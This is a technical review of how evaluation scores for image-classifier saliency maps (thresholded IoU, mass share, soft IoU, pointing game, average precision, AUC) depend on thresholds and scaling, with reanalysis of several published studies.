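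Part of this variation comes from the size of the mask rather than the quality of the map. For an object of 247 pixels, even a map that ranks every object pixel first scores only 0.40 (100/247) if K is 100 and 0.41 (247/600) if K is 600. No map can score above 0.5 unless K is between 124 and 493, which is 3% to 12% of a SMERF image. This limit is the same for every method because every mask has K pixels. But if the threshold is a fraction of the map's maximum, different methods get masks of different sizes, and the threshold can favour one method over another.

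### Progress that came partly from a fixed threshold

This problem arose earlier in weakly supervised object localisation, where researchers usually locate objects by thresholding the maps of networks trained only on image labels. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six papers that used a fixed threshold of 0.2.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, checked the papers and code of six methods and found that thresholds were less uniform. The original class activation mapping set its threshold at 20% of the map's maximum. CutMix, one of the six on the *MinMaxCAM* list, used 15%, and its code first subtracted the map's lowest value, a step its paper did not mention. One paper searched for the best threshold, and another did not discuss the threshold.

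Between 2016 and 2019, the best published localization accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs. Many of the new methods hid or erased the most distinctive parts of objects during training so the network would learn to use other parts too. In one example, the original map of a duck has a sharp peak on the face, while the maps from two later methods extend over the body. At a fixed threshold, a wider map gives a larger box, which may fit the duck better. But lowering the threshold for the original map would also enlarge its box.

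Choe and colleagues scored each method at its own best threshold. Their measure, MaxBoxAcc, is the share of images in which the box reaches an IoU of 0.5, at whichever single threshold makes that share largest. For a dataset with outlines, they summarized pixel precision and recall over all thresholds. They trained class activation mapping and five later methods on three networks and three datasets, and tried 30 random settings for each combination. Class activation mapping averaged 63.8%. The best of the later methods averaged only 0.2 points more, and three did worse.

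This result does not isolate the effect of the threshold, because Choe and colleagues also gave every method the same training schedule and the same number of annotated images for tuning. They name differences in both as further reasons for the earlier gains. Their plots of accuracy against threshold are more direct evidence. On ImageNet, the methods reach their best accuracy at different thresholds, but those accuracies are similar.

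MaxBoxAcc still depends on a cut-off, the required IoU of 0.5. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that a box with an IoU of 0.499 scores the same as one with 0.01. It cites a MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on the bird photographs, which makes the task look nearly solved, although the IoU was only 73.12%. Choe and colleagues had already proposed a second version that averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

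### Why maps of different shapes lose different amounts

How much of a mask survives a higher threshold depends on how quickly the map's values fall away from the maximum. Suppose the object is a disc of 1,000 pixels and three maps are all centred on it. The first has a sharp peak, with values that fall exponentially with distance from the centre. The second is a smooth blob with the profile of a bell curve. The third is two-valued, with 1 on a disc of 600 pixels inside the object and 0 everywhere else. At a threshold $\tau$, given as a fraction of the maximum, their masks have the following areas (the constants 600 and 1,000 set the width of each map):

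$$A_{\text{peak}} = 600\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2, \qquad A_{\text{blob}} = 1000\,\ln\tfrac{1}{\tau}, \qquad A_{\text{two-valued}} = 600$$

| Map | Pixels in the mask at 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak | 870 / 288 / 76 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Smooth blob | 1,204 / 693 / 357 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Two-valued | 600 / 600 / 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

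Each map scores highest at one of the three thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 removes 91% of the sharp peak's mask and 70% of the blob's. These percentages would be the same for wider or narrower maps of the same shape. But the peak and the blob rank the pixels in the same order, so a top-K threshold would give both an IoU of 1.

A higher threshold can also raise the score. If the blob had three times the area, its mask would be much too large at a threshold of 0.3, and raising the threshold to 0.7 would increase its IoU from 0.28 to 0.93.

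### Seven methods on skin images

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how the threshold affects IoU on real maps. The network classified photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not, and the regions of interest were outlines of the lesions in 500 test images. The seven methods were four versions of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but ranks segments of the image instead of single pixels. Aksoy rescaled each map to 0–1 and computed its IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

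The table gives the mean IoU at three of these thresholds, with each method's rank in brackets. The last column is the average over the whole range, calculated from Aksoy's areas under the curve.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Average, 0.05 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 (1) | 0.233 (1) | 0.148 (2) | 0.205 (1) |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 (2) | 0.110 (4) | 0.054 (4) | 0.130 (3) |
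| Grad-CAM | 0.186 (3) | 0.127 (3) | 0.067 (3) | 0.127 (4) |
| LIME | 0.157 (4) | 0.157 (2) | 0.157 (1) | 0.157 (2) |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.151 (5) | 0.079 (5) | 0.041 (6) | 0.108 (6) |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.143 (6) | 0.079 (6) | 0.047 (5) | 0.109 (5) |
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.090 (7) | 0.042 (7) | 0.020 (7) | 0.067 (7) |

The threshold mostly affects LIME's rank. LIME moves from fourth place to first without any change in its score, because every other method's score falls. XRAI drops from first to second, and plain integrated gradients is last throughout. Between 0.3 and 0.7, five of the 21 pairs of methods change order, and three of those pairs involve LIME. The other two pairs are Grad-CAM and the SmoothGrad version, and the guided version and the blur version. Aksoy found no significant difference within either pair over the full range.

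LIME's average IoU stays at 0.1565 to four decimal places as the threshold rises, almost certainly because the LIME maps had only two values. Aksoy attributes the constant score to LIME's use of superpixels, segments of the image that each get a single value. But XRAI also works with segments, and its IoU nearly halves between 0.3 and 0.7. If LIME's segments had different values, some of them would drop out of the mask as the threshold rose. Some earlier step must then have decided which segments to include, so LIME's score still depends on a threshold other than the one Aksoy varied.

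The remaining methods behave much like the peak and the blob in the example. As the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7, plain integrated gradients keeps 22% of its IoU and the smoother Grad-CAM keeps 36%. The gradient methods all have a higher IoU at 0.3 than at 0.5 or 0.7, which contradicts Aksoy's statement that low thresholds penalise their concentrated maps.

### Percentage points, areas and a missing baseline

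The paper's most striking claim is that the threshold alone can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points. A ranking of seven methods has places, not percentage points, and the figure comes from something else. Aksoy calculated how far the area under the IoU curve lies above or below the IoU at a single threshold:

$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{IoU}(\tau)}{\text{IoU}(\tau)} \times 100\%$$

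For plain integrated gradients, the area is 0.0606, which is 32.9% below its IoU at a threshold of 0.3 and 202.7% above its IoU at 0.7. This difference of 235.6 percentage points is so large mainly because the second percentage is calculated by dividing by the very small IoU at 0.7. The IoU fell by only 0.07, from 0.090 to 0.020, and the method stayed in last place. XRAI's IoU fell by almost twice as much, but its relative difference moved by only 58 points because its IoU at 0.7 was still well above zero.

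The area also has a problem of scale. The thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.95, an interval of length 0.9, and Aksoy did not divide by that length. A method with the same IoU at every threshold therefore gets an area 10% smaller than its IoU. This accounts for the whole of LIME's relative difference, which is −10.0% at all three thresholds:

$$0.9 \times 0.1565 = 0.1409$$

Aksoy nevertheless tested this difference for statistical significance and reported p < 0.001. The test adds no information, because the smaller number is just the larger one multiplied by 0.9.

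The missing division shrinks every area by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between methods. XRAI's area is still 31% larger than LIME's. But the missing division distorts every comparison between an area and an IoU. For example, correcting it changes Grad-CAM's relative difference at 0.5 from −9.5% to about +0.6%, so its IoU at that threshold is almost exactly its average.

Aksoy also reports no chance level. A rough baseline is a mask that selects the whole image, because its IoU equals the share of the image that the lesion fills, which can be estimated from the lesion sizes in the paper. The 207 large lesions each fill at least 14% of the image, and the 160 medium ones more than 6.9%. Even if the small lesions had no area, the whole-image mask would average an IoU of 0.08. At a threshold of 0.7, five of the seven methods score below that. Their masks have probably become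 too small for IoU to show much about where the maps point.

Lesion size also changes the ranking. Ranked by area under the curve, the blur version of integrated gradients is second on small lesions and sixth on large ones, while LIME moves from fifth to second. A ranking for the whole collection therefore depends on the mix of lesion sizes as well as the threshold.

### What changes between thresholded and continuous scores

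Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, tested the effect of thresholding with more scores and on more kinds of data: images of simple shapes, three-dimensional versions of these shapes, brain MRI slices and chest CT scans. For each object, they made four regions of interest: the filled outline, its boundary, a box and a small marker at the centre. They compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, plain gradients and guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

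Their main scores were IoU, the pointing game, mass share and the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the mask and the region are at their worst-matched point. Each score had a thresholded version and a continuous version. In the main comparison, the thresholded version used the top 10% of pixels. The continuous version used the map's values.

For each saliency method, Karagoz and colleagues ranked the four types of region by the method's average score, once with thresholding and once with the continuous version. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the four methods, tau was 0.67 for the simple shapes, 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans. Because these figures compare rankings of region types, they do not show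 whether thresholding changes the ranking of the saliency methods.

A method's top-ranked region appears to be the one on which it compares best with the other methods. Karagoz and colleagues expressed each score in standard deviations above or below a mean before averaging the scores. In the appendix, the averages for each type of region add up to zero over the four methods, which implies that the mean was taken over those methods. In the continuous version for chest scans, Grad-CAM's top region is the box, but its average there is −0.51, still the worst of the four methods.

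The same appendix has the data needed to calculate how closely the two versions' results for the methods agree. The last column of the table shows this agreement for each of the four types of region, along with the average.

| Dataset | Tau for the order of regions (published) | Tau for the order of methods (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Brain MRI | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 0.42 | 0.17 |
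| Chest CT | −0.17 | 0.42 |

Agreement about the methods is never negative and is lowest for the three-dimensional shapes, not the chest scans. Thresholding still changes the top method in nine of the 16 combinations of dataset and region type. On brain scans, Grad-CAM replaces guided Grad-CAM as the best method for all four types of region. With boxes around the three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients falls from first to last.

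The threshold doesn't explain all of these changes, because the definitions of some scores also change. The thresholded Hausdorff distance measures the worst mismatch across both directions, while the continuous version averages distances in one direction only. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four methods lowers tau by a third. The chest results come from only 50 annotated scans, and some of the differences behind them are tiny. For example, plain gradients average 1.069 for the filled outline and 1.064 for the boundary.

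### Which scores and maps are most sensitive

Karagoz and colleagues also varied the threshold, selecting ten shares of the pixels from 1% to 100%. They measured each score's sensitivity by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the ten results. The pointing game varied least, IoU and mass share varied moderately, and the Hausdorff distance varied most.

The pointing game is stable by definition, since the highest pixel is in the mask at every threshold. The Hausdorff distance is a distance in the image and has no upper limit, while the other scores run from 0 to 1. If the spread of the Hausdorff distance was calculated in pixels, as the paper's definitions suggest, it would look larger even if the score were no less reliable.

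Small regions have the opposite effect. In the simple images, the marker at an object's centre is a disc with a radius of two pixels, which covers 13 pixels. A mask of the top 10% of pixels in a 224 by 224 image covers about 5,000, so its IoU with one marker can't exceed 0.003. A score that is always close to zero has little room to vary, which may be why the paper describes markers as more stable than outlines and boundaries.

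Karagoz and colleagues report that compact, region-like maps such as Grad-CAM's are more stable under IoU than diffuse ones, because thresholding removes the diffuse maps' weak values. This is plausible, but the appendix doesn't clearly support it. When the region is a box, Grad-CAM's IoU is in the least robust third of all results on all four datasets, while integrated gradients is in that third only on the chest scans. One possible reason is that the interquartile range measures absolute changes, so a method with a high IoU can drop by more.

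The second measure is the share of thresholds at which the score has settled close to its final value. By this measure, Grad-CAM is the more stable of the two methods on chest scans but not on either set of shapes. However, the final value is the score at 100%, when the mask includes everything the map highlights. A method's score can settle early and still vary a great deal between 5% and 30%, where a threshold is more useful.

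### What to report with an IoU score

Readers can compare two IoU scores only if they can tell how each paper made its masks. Authors should report their preprocessing, including how they reduced the colour channels to one value, treated negative values, blurred the map and rescaled it. They should also say whether the method's output was already a mask, which would have explained LIME's constant score. Publishing the code helps too, since the CutMix paper describes a different way of rescaling from the one in its code.

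A paper should state its thresholding rule precisely enough for others to reproduce it. "A threshold of 0.2" could mean 20% of the maximum, 20% of the range between the lowest and highest values, or the top 20% of pixels. If the number of pixels kept is set to the object's area, the paper should say so. If the authors searched for the best threshold, they should say which images they used. Choe and colleagues set aside images for tuning other settings, but MaxBoxAcc still uses the threshold that gives the best score on the images being evaluated.

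Aksoy recommends reporting how results change with the threshold, as do Karagoz and colleagues. The most useful way to do this is to plot each method's IoU against the threshold, together with the average mask size at each threshold and the score of a random mask of the same size. Plotted this way, Aksoy's results would show XRAI ahead of LIME up to a threshold of roughly 0.68 and behind it at 0.7. When two curves cross like this, anyone who claims that one method has the higher IoU has to state the thresholds at which that is true.

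## Scores that keep the attribution values

The simplest way to avoid choosing a threshold is to score the map without making a mask. A score can add up the map's values, as mass share does, or use only the pixels' ranking by value. Ranking discards how much higher one pixel's value is than another's, so rank-based scores miss some of the same differences between maps that a mask does.

### One formula under several names

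*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the other names for mass share, "energy-based pointing game". Its method weights a network's feature maps by how much each one raises the class score. *SS-CAM* (2020), a later variant, writes the map's total as the sum inside the box plus the sum over the rest of the image, which gives the same result. Despite its name, this score has little in common with the pointing game, because it does not treat the position of the highest pixel differently from any other.

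Relevance mass accuracy, from Arras and colleagues, is the same ratio with an object's outline as the region. Kim and colleagues compute attribution focus level by scaling the map to total 1 and then adding up the values on each object, which gives the same ratio. Karagoz and colleagues also define a "background energy ratio", which is 1 minus mass share and so adds no information.

The versions can still give different results, mainly because of negative values. Score-CAM's own maps have none, because its last step sets them to zero. For methods with signed output, such as integrated gradients, whoever computes the score has to decide how to handle the negative values.

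Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tried to use the negative values. They joined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and started from an existing score called Focus, which is mass share computed from positive values only, with those two photographs as the region. They then treated the map like a classifier's predictions. Positive values on the two photographs of the explained class are true positives, while on the other two, positive values are false positives and negative values are true negatives. Focus then becomes precision, and the negative values allow further scores such as specificity, the share of the attribution on the other two photographs that is negative.

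Precision and specificity can differ widely. B-cos networks, which are built to produce their own saliency maps, had high precision but a specificity close to 0 because their maps contain almost no negative values. This is not necessarily a fault, since a map with 99% of its value on the right photographs and a faint positive remainder on the others also has a specificity of 0.

Fresz and colleagues rescaled their maps by dividing by the largest absolute value, which keeps zero at zero and leaves all their scores unchanged.

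### Soft versions of IoU and the pointing game

Karagoz and colleagues give a version of IoU that works on the map's values directly. With $A_i$ as the map's value at pixel $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $G_i$ equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, it is

$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(A_i, G_i)}{\sum_i \max(A_i, G_i)}$$

Inside the region, the smaller of the two numbers is the map's value and the larger is 1. Outside, the smaller is 0 and the larger is the map's value. If $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ are the sums of the map's values inside and outside a region of $|G|$ pixels, the formula becomes

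$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{S_{\text{in}}}{|G| + S_{\text{out}}}, \qquad \text{mass share} = \frac{S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{in}} + S_{\text{out}}}$$

Soft IoU differs from mass share only in its denominator, which includes the region's area instead of the attribution inside the region. Soft IoU therefore can't exceed mass share, and the two are equal only if every pixel in the region has the value 1.

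In the two-object example, object A has the value 1 throughout, so its soft IoU and mass share are both 0.75. Object B's pixels have the value 0.8, so its soft IoU is 80/(100 + 247 + 3.7), or 0.23, slightly below its mass share of 0.24.

Soft IoU depends on how the map was scaled, because it compares the map with a region whose pixels all equal 1. If a single background pixel in the example had the value 2, dividing by the maximum would halve every other value. A's soft IoU would fall from 0.75 to 0.43, while its mass share would still be 0.74. A map whose values fall off steeply also scores low, even with a perfect ranking. Soft IoU is only 0.18 for the 100-pixel example used earlier to compare thresholds, in which the second pixel has half the value of the first, the third has a third of it, and so on.

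Karagoz and colleagues also introduce a soft pointing game:

$$\text{soft pointing game} = \frac{\sum_i A_i^{\alpha}\, G_i}{\sum_i A_i^{\alpha}}$$

When the exponent $\alpha$ is 1, the score equals mass share. A larger exponent gives the highest values more weight. In the example, B's score is 0.21 with an exponent of 2, 0.14 with 4 and 0.04 with 10. As the exponent grows further, the score approaches that of the ordinary pointing game, because only the highest-valued pixels count. If several pixels tie for the highest value, the score approaches the share of them that lie in the region. The exponent works like a gradual threshold, and a reader needs to know its value to interpret the score.

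### Averaging over thresholds

IoU averaged over many thresholds is closely related to soft IoU. A pixel with value 0.8 is in the mask at every threshold up to 0.8, which is 80% of the thresholds from 0 to 1. The average number of pixels shared by mask and region is therefore $S_{\text{in}}$, and the average size of their union is $|G| + S_{\text{out}}$. Soft IoU divides the first average by the second, while threshold-averaged IoU computes the ratio at each threshold and then averages the ratios.

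For the original two-object map, the order of these steps hardly matters. But if the background rises from 0.001 to 0.1, A's soft IoU drops from 0.75 to 0.35, while its average IoU over the 19 thresholds used before drops only from 0.76 to 0.69. The background fills the mask at just two of those thresholds, so it lowers only two of the 19 ratios in the average IoU. Soft IoU averages the unions before dividing, and those two large masks dominate that average.

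Thresholds can also be set by share of the total attribution instead of by pixel value. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) selects the highest pixels until they hold a given percentage of the map's total, then checks whether they lie in the object's box. Random maps scored near zero at every percentage, which suggests that a single selected pixel outside the box counted as a miss. Guided Grad-CAM did best below 67% and the paper's own method did best from there on, so reporting a single percentage would have hidden the change in ranking.

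In the two-object map, a sweep of this kind selects only pixels of A until it reaches 75% of the total, and then it starts selecting pixels of B. The score changes at A's mass share, so the full curve contains the information that a single top-K mask loses.

### Scores that use only the order of the pixels

Arras and colleagues proposed a second score, relevance rank accuracy. It takes the K highest pixels, where K is the region's area, and reports the fraction that lie inside the region. This is the fraction from which top-K IoU follows, so each score can be computed from the other:

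$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{2 \times \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

On a single image the two always put maps in the same order, though their averages over many images may not.

Arras and colleagues prefer their two scores to IoU because IoU is higher for maps that fill the whole object, even though a classifier may need only part of it. Mass share avoids this problem, but rank accuracy doesn't, since it rises and falls with top-K IoU.

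Average precision uses the full ranking of pixels, from highest value to lowest, instead of a fixed K. For each pixel in the region, precision is the fraction of pixels up to and including that pixel in the ranking that belong to the region. The score is the average of these fractions. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random pixel from the region has a higher value than a random pixel from outside it, with ties counting as half.

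The next table rescores the two-object map and three altered versions of it. All figures are new calculations from the sizes used earlier, not published results. Tied pixels enter the ranking together for average precision and in random order for rank accuracy.

| Score | A | B | B, with its value halved to 0.4 | A, with the background at 0.1 | A, with only one of its pixels highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
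| Mass share | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Soft pointing game, exponent 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Soft IoU | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| IoU averaged over 19 thresholds | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

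Average precision for A is 1 as long as B's value is below A's. Halving B's value changes none of the three order-based scores. So a score may not reflect magnitudes even if it uses no threshold.

B has a high AUC of 0.94, even though the map ranks it second, because background makes up nearly all of the image outside B and has lower values than B. The AUC would still be 0.94 if B's value were 0.002, barely above the background and invisible in a heatmap. For small regions, AUC mostly measures whether an object stands out from the background at all, so a map can score well on several objects at once.

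Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, object to order-based scoring on principle. They studied tests that delete or restore an image's pixels in the order given by the map, but their objection also applies to comparisons with a region. When they added 10% of a map's maximum value to every pixel, including unimportant ones, the score they tested stayed the same. In the two-object map, adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves all three order-based scores unchanged but cuts A's mass share from 0.75 to 0.37.

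Walker and colleagues' alternative subtracts a penalty when a pixel's share of the total attribution differs from its share of the change in the model's output. In their example of a warplane, one map scored higher than another (0.992 to 0.975) when only the order of the pixels counted, but lower (0.809 to 0.908) after the penalty. They regard the second result as correct because the map that scored lower looks noisier. That is a judgement by eye, and it assumes that the saliency method's values are meant to be proportional to effects on the output, which is not the case for a plain gradient map.

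Scores based on pixel order and scores based on magnitude can also favour different methods on real photographs. *LaFAM* (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) compares Grad-CAM with its own method, which averages the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and doesn't use a class score. The scores below, in per cent, are for a ResNet-50 classifier on 753 PASCAL VOC images with object outlines. Top-K intersection is the share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie on the object, for a chosen K.

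| Score | Grad-CAM | LaFAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| AUC | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| Top-K intersection | 65.5 | 63.4 |
| Mass share | 40.4 | 37.1 |

On VOC, three scores favour LaFAM and two favour Grad-CAM. The evidence for LaFAM is weak, because its lead in the pointing game comes from three images, and all five scores favoured Grad-CAM on 11,294 images from ImageNet-S. The largest gap on VOC is in mass share, where Grad-CAM puts more of its attribution value on the object, even though the two methods rank the pixels about equally well.

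### What mass share gets wrong

Mass share favours large regions, as with the largest object in SMERF. In the mosaics of Fresz and colleagues, the chance level is 0.5 because photographs of the right class fill half the image. Dividing mass share by the region's share of the image puts chance at 1 for every region, but the maximum score then depends on the region's size. It is 10 for an object that fills a tenth of the image and 2 for one that fills half.

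Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, removed the effect of area in another way. They pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and one to name the scene. For each saliency method, they subtracted the object's score under the scene network from its score under the object network. Both scores cover the same region, so a map that did not depend on the network would get 0.

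Li and colleagues did this once with the average value per object pixel and once with the object's share of the map's total. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the largest difference of five methods by average value (0.49) and the smallest by share (0.21). Contrastive excitation backprop came second by average value (0.27) and first by share (0.65). They consider the first comparison unfair to the other methods because Grad-CAM tends to give high values. They attribute its low result in the second to its 7 by 7 grid, which makes the map spill over the edges of the object. On VGG16, where the grid is 14 by 14, Grad-CAM came second by share with 0.69. Dividing by the total corrects for how high a method's values generally are, but it penalises coarse maps whether or not they are centred on the right object.

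Faint values over a large background are a more serious problem, as the fourth column of scores in the rescored table shows. The way perturbation methods compute a map can produce such a background. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and adds up the masks, weighting each by the class score of the visible part. Suppose every pixel is visible half the time, and the class score averages 0.6 when the object is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden. The object's pixels then average 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and pixels that make no difference average 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the object fills a tenth of the image, its mass share is only 0.12, even though the map separates it perfectly from everything else. Subtracting the map's lowest value from every pixel would raise that share to 1.

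This may explain a large gap reported by *G-CAME* (2023), a paper on explaining object detectors. D-RISE, the version of RISE for detectors, had its peak inside the object's box in 86% of cases, but only 18.4% of the map's total value lay there. The paper's own method scored 98% and more than 65%. That method multiplies its maps by a bell-shaped weight around the detected object, which removes value far from the box regardless of which parts of the image the detector used. *G-CAME* describes the difference as a drastic reduction in noise. But if the D-RISE maps had a constant floor like the one in the example, subtracting it would remove much of that noise. Walker and colleagues count insensitivity to such a constant as a defect of order-based scores, but for RISE it would be an advantage.

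Li and colleagues found a similar contrast for RISE itself. It did well in the pointing game but scored lowest when they selected all pixels above half the maximum and measured what fraction lay on the object. This score is a thresholded version of mass share, and a high floor affects it too. In the example above, the floor is 83% of the maximum, so the mask would cover the whole image. Li and colleagues instead suggest that covering parts of an image produces inputs unlike the training data, which distorts the class scores. Both effects could contribute, and rescoring the maps after subtracting their lowest values would help to separate them.

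Mass share also changes under operations that keep the ranking of the pixels. Squaring the two-object map with the brighter background raises A's share from 0.35 to 0.71, since squaring turns 0.1 into 0.01 but leaves 1 unchanged. Capping high values changes the share when a map has outliers. If one background pixel in the original map had the value 100, A's share would be 0.57, and capping the map at 1 would bring it back to 0.74.

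Finally, mass share doesn't require a map to show much of the object. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score by placing all its attribution on a single pixel in the object, which would tell the user almost nothing. Mass share therefore works best with a score that depends on how much of the object the map covers, such as average precision. A low coverage score is a reason to look at the maps but doesn't prove an error, since the classifier may use only part of the object.

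### The scores compared

The table below lists the properties of each score for maps without negative values. A score "registers a weaker second object" if it changes when the second object's value changes while remaining below the first object's value.

| Score | Needs a threshold | Registers a weaker second object | Resists diffuse noise | Rewards coverage of the whole object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
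| Pointing game | no | no | yes | no |
| IoU at a fraction of the maximum | yes | only when it crosses the threshold | yes, if the noise is below the threshold | yes |
| Top-K IoU | yes, set by the region's area | no | yes, if the noise is below the object | yes |
| Mass share | no | yes | no | no |
| Soft pointing game | no, but needs an exponent | yes, less with a higher exponent | better with a higher exponent | no |
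| Soft IoU | no, but needs a 0–1 scale | yes | no | yes |
| IoU averaged over thresholds | a range of them | yes, in steps | mostly | yes |
| Relevance rank accuracy | yes, set by the region's area | no | yes, if the noise is below the object | yes |
| Average precision | no | only its place in the order | yes, if the noise is below the object | yes |
| AUC | no | only its place in the order | yes, if the noise is below the object | yes |

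## What a high score shows about the model and for its users

A score can be no more reliable than the region of interest it is measured against, and in most photographs that is the region where people expect the model to look. Suppose maps for Kim and colleagues' baseball bat classifier are scored against an outline of the bat. If the classifier recognises bats by the hitter and the glove, a faithful map highlights them, misses the bat and scores close to 0, while a method that outlines the bat regardless of the classifier scores close to 1.

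| Map | Score if the classifier uses the bat | Score if it uses the hitter and the glove |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the classifier | high | low |
| Always outlines the bat | high | high |
| Highlights empty background | low | low |

A method that always outlines the labelled object therefore scores at least as well as a faithful one, whatever the classifier uses. This holds for the pointing game, IoU and mass share, because all three reward an outline of the bat.

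Marking a different region helps only if the classifier uses the same features in every image. Kim and colleagues also describe a classifier that relies on the glove when there is a hitter in the picture and on the bat when there isn't. An outline of the bat is therefore the right region only in pictures without a hitter.

For the pointing game, it is easy to calculate how misleading the score can be. Let $q$ be the share of images in which the pixel that matters most to the classifier lies on the marked object. A method that always found this pixel would score $q$, not 1. If a method scores $s$ instead, its peak must be in the wrong place in at least a share

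$$|s - q|$$

of the images. With $q = 0.8$, a score of 0.95 means that in at least 15% of the images the map peaks on the object although the classifier relies mainly on something else. A score of exactly 0.8 is compatible with a perfect method. It is also compatible with one that misses the object in 20% of the images and wrongly peaks on it in another 20%. For an ordinary collection of photographs, nobody knows $q$.

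### What the classifier's accuracy adds

Kim and colleagues argue that a classifier can be accurate without using the object, because datasets often contain spurious correlations that let it get the right answer for the wrong reason. They grant that the usual reply is intuitive, namely that an accurate classifier probably does use the object, so $q$ should be high.

A classifier can be highly accurate without using the object it is meant to detect. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test photographs contain a baseball bat, and a hitter with a glove appears in 480 of these and in only 10 of the others. A classifier that relies only on the hitter and glove would be right in 970 cases, or 97%. Its accuracy would drop sharply on photographs of bats in a shop window. Accuracy is therefore much better evidence that a classifier uses the object when the test images break up such correlations, but most test sets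 come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlations.

Many object classes appear against such varied backgrounds that a classifier could use little besides the object to identify them. For these classes, a high score is weak evidence that the map is faithful, and a very low score is a reason to suspect a fault in the map or the classifier.

Scores are more informative when the classifier and the images stay the same, because $q$ is then the same for every map. In the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, VarGrad scored 0.92 and Grad-CAM 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2. The two methods must have disagreed on at least 37% of the images about whether the most important pixel was inside the box, and they can't both have been right on those images. The classifier's reasoning can't explain the gap, because it was the same for both methods.

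The same applies to different settings of one method, such as the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad or the layer used in Grad-CAM. If a change in settings raises the score, the improvement comes from the maps, but they may not be more faithful. Multiplying every map by a bell-shaped weight around the object, as *G-CAME* does for detectors, would raise most scores even if the classifier used the background.

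### Pasted objects and inserted marks

SMERF used synthetic images to control which features predict the label, instead of relying on expectations about what the model uses. Other researchers have tried to get the same control with photographs. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Yang and Kim (2019), who combined the object from one photograph with the background from another. This method lets researchers choose whether the object or the background predicts the label. If the label names the background, and every object appears equally often on every background, the object carries no information about the label. A saliency map of a network trained on these labels should assign low values to the object.

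The object and scene networks of Li and colleagues follow this design. A method that outlines the object regardless of the network would score well against an expected region, but comparing two networks on the same images exposes it, because its maps would be the same for both.

When the labels are balanced, the object doesn't help the network predict the label, but the network may still use it. Checking this would require swapping the object and seeing whether the class score changes. The design also covers only cases where a single region decides the answer, so it can't reproduce SMERF's complex rules. For the simple rules, Kim and colleagues report that their results roughly agree with Yang and Kim's.

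Zhou and colleagues (2022) instead manipulated the images in a way whose effect on the prediction they knew. A simplified version shows why tying labels to a manipulation gives such strong evidence that a network uses it. Suppose researchers label photographs by tossing a coin and put a small watermark on every photograph labelled 1. Nothing else in a photograph predicts its label, so a network that ignored the watermark would be right about half the time on new images.

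Let $d$ be the share of photographs for which adding the watermark changes the network's answer from 0 to 1. The network is always right on these and right at most half the time, on average, on the rest. Its accuracy is therefore at most $d + (1-d)/2$, which gives

$$d \ge 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

If a network has 95% accuracy, the watermark must change its answer on at least 90% of the photographs. On these photographs, the watermark fully qualifies as a verified region, which anyone can confirm by removing it.

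The watermark is still a single artificial feature, and Kim and colleagues distinguish this work from their own on that basis. A method might also find the watermark only because it stands out, as an edge detector would. As in parts of SMERF, there is nothing to highlight when the label is 0. Both designs test saliency methods on networks that researchers trained for the purpose, so applying the results to an ordinary classifier requires assuming that the methods behave similarly on it.

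### Grids in which some cells can't affect the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele used VGG11 and ResNet-18 networks already trained on ImageNet, with no special training, and controlled which parts of the input could reach each output.

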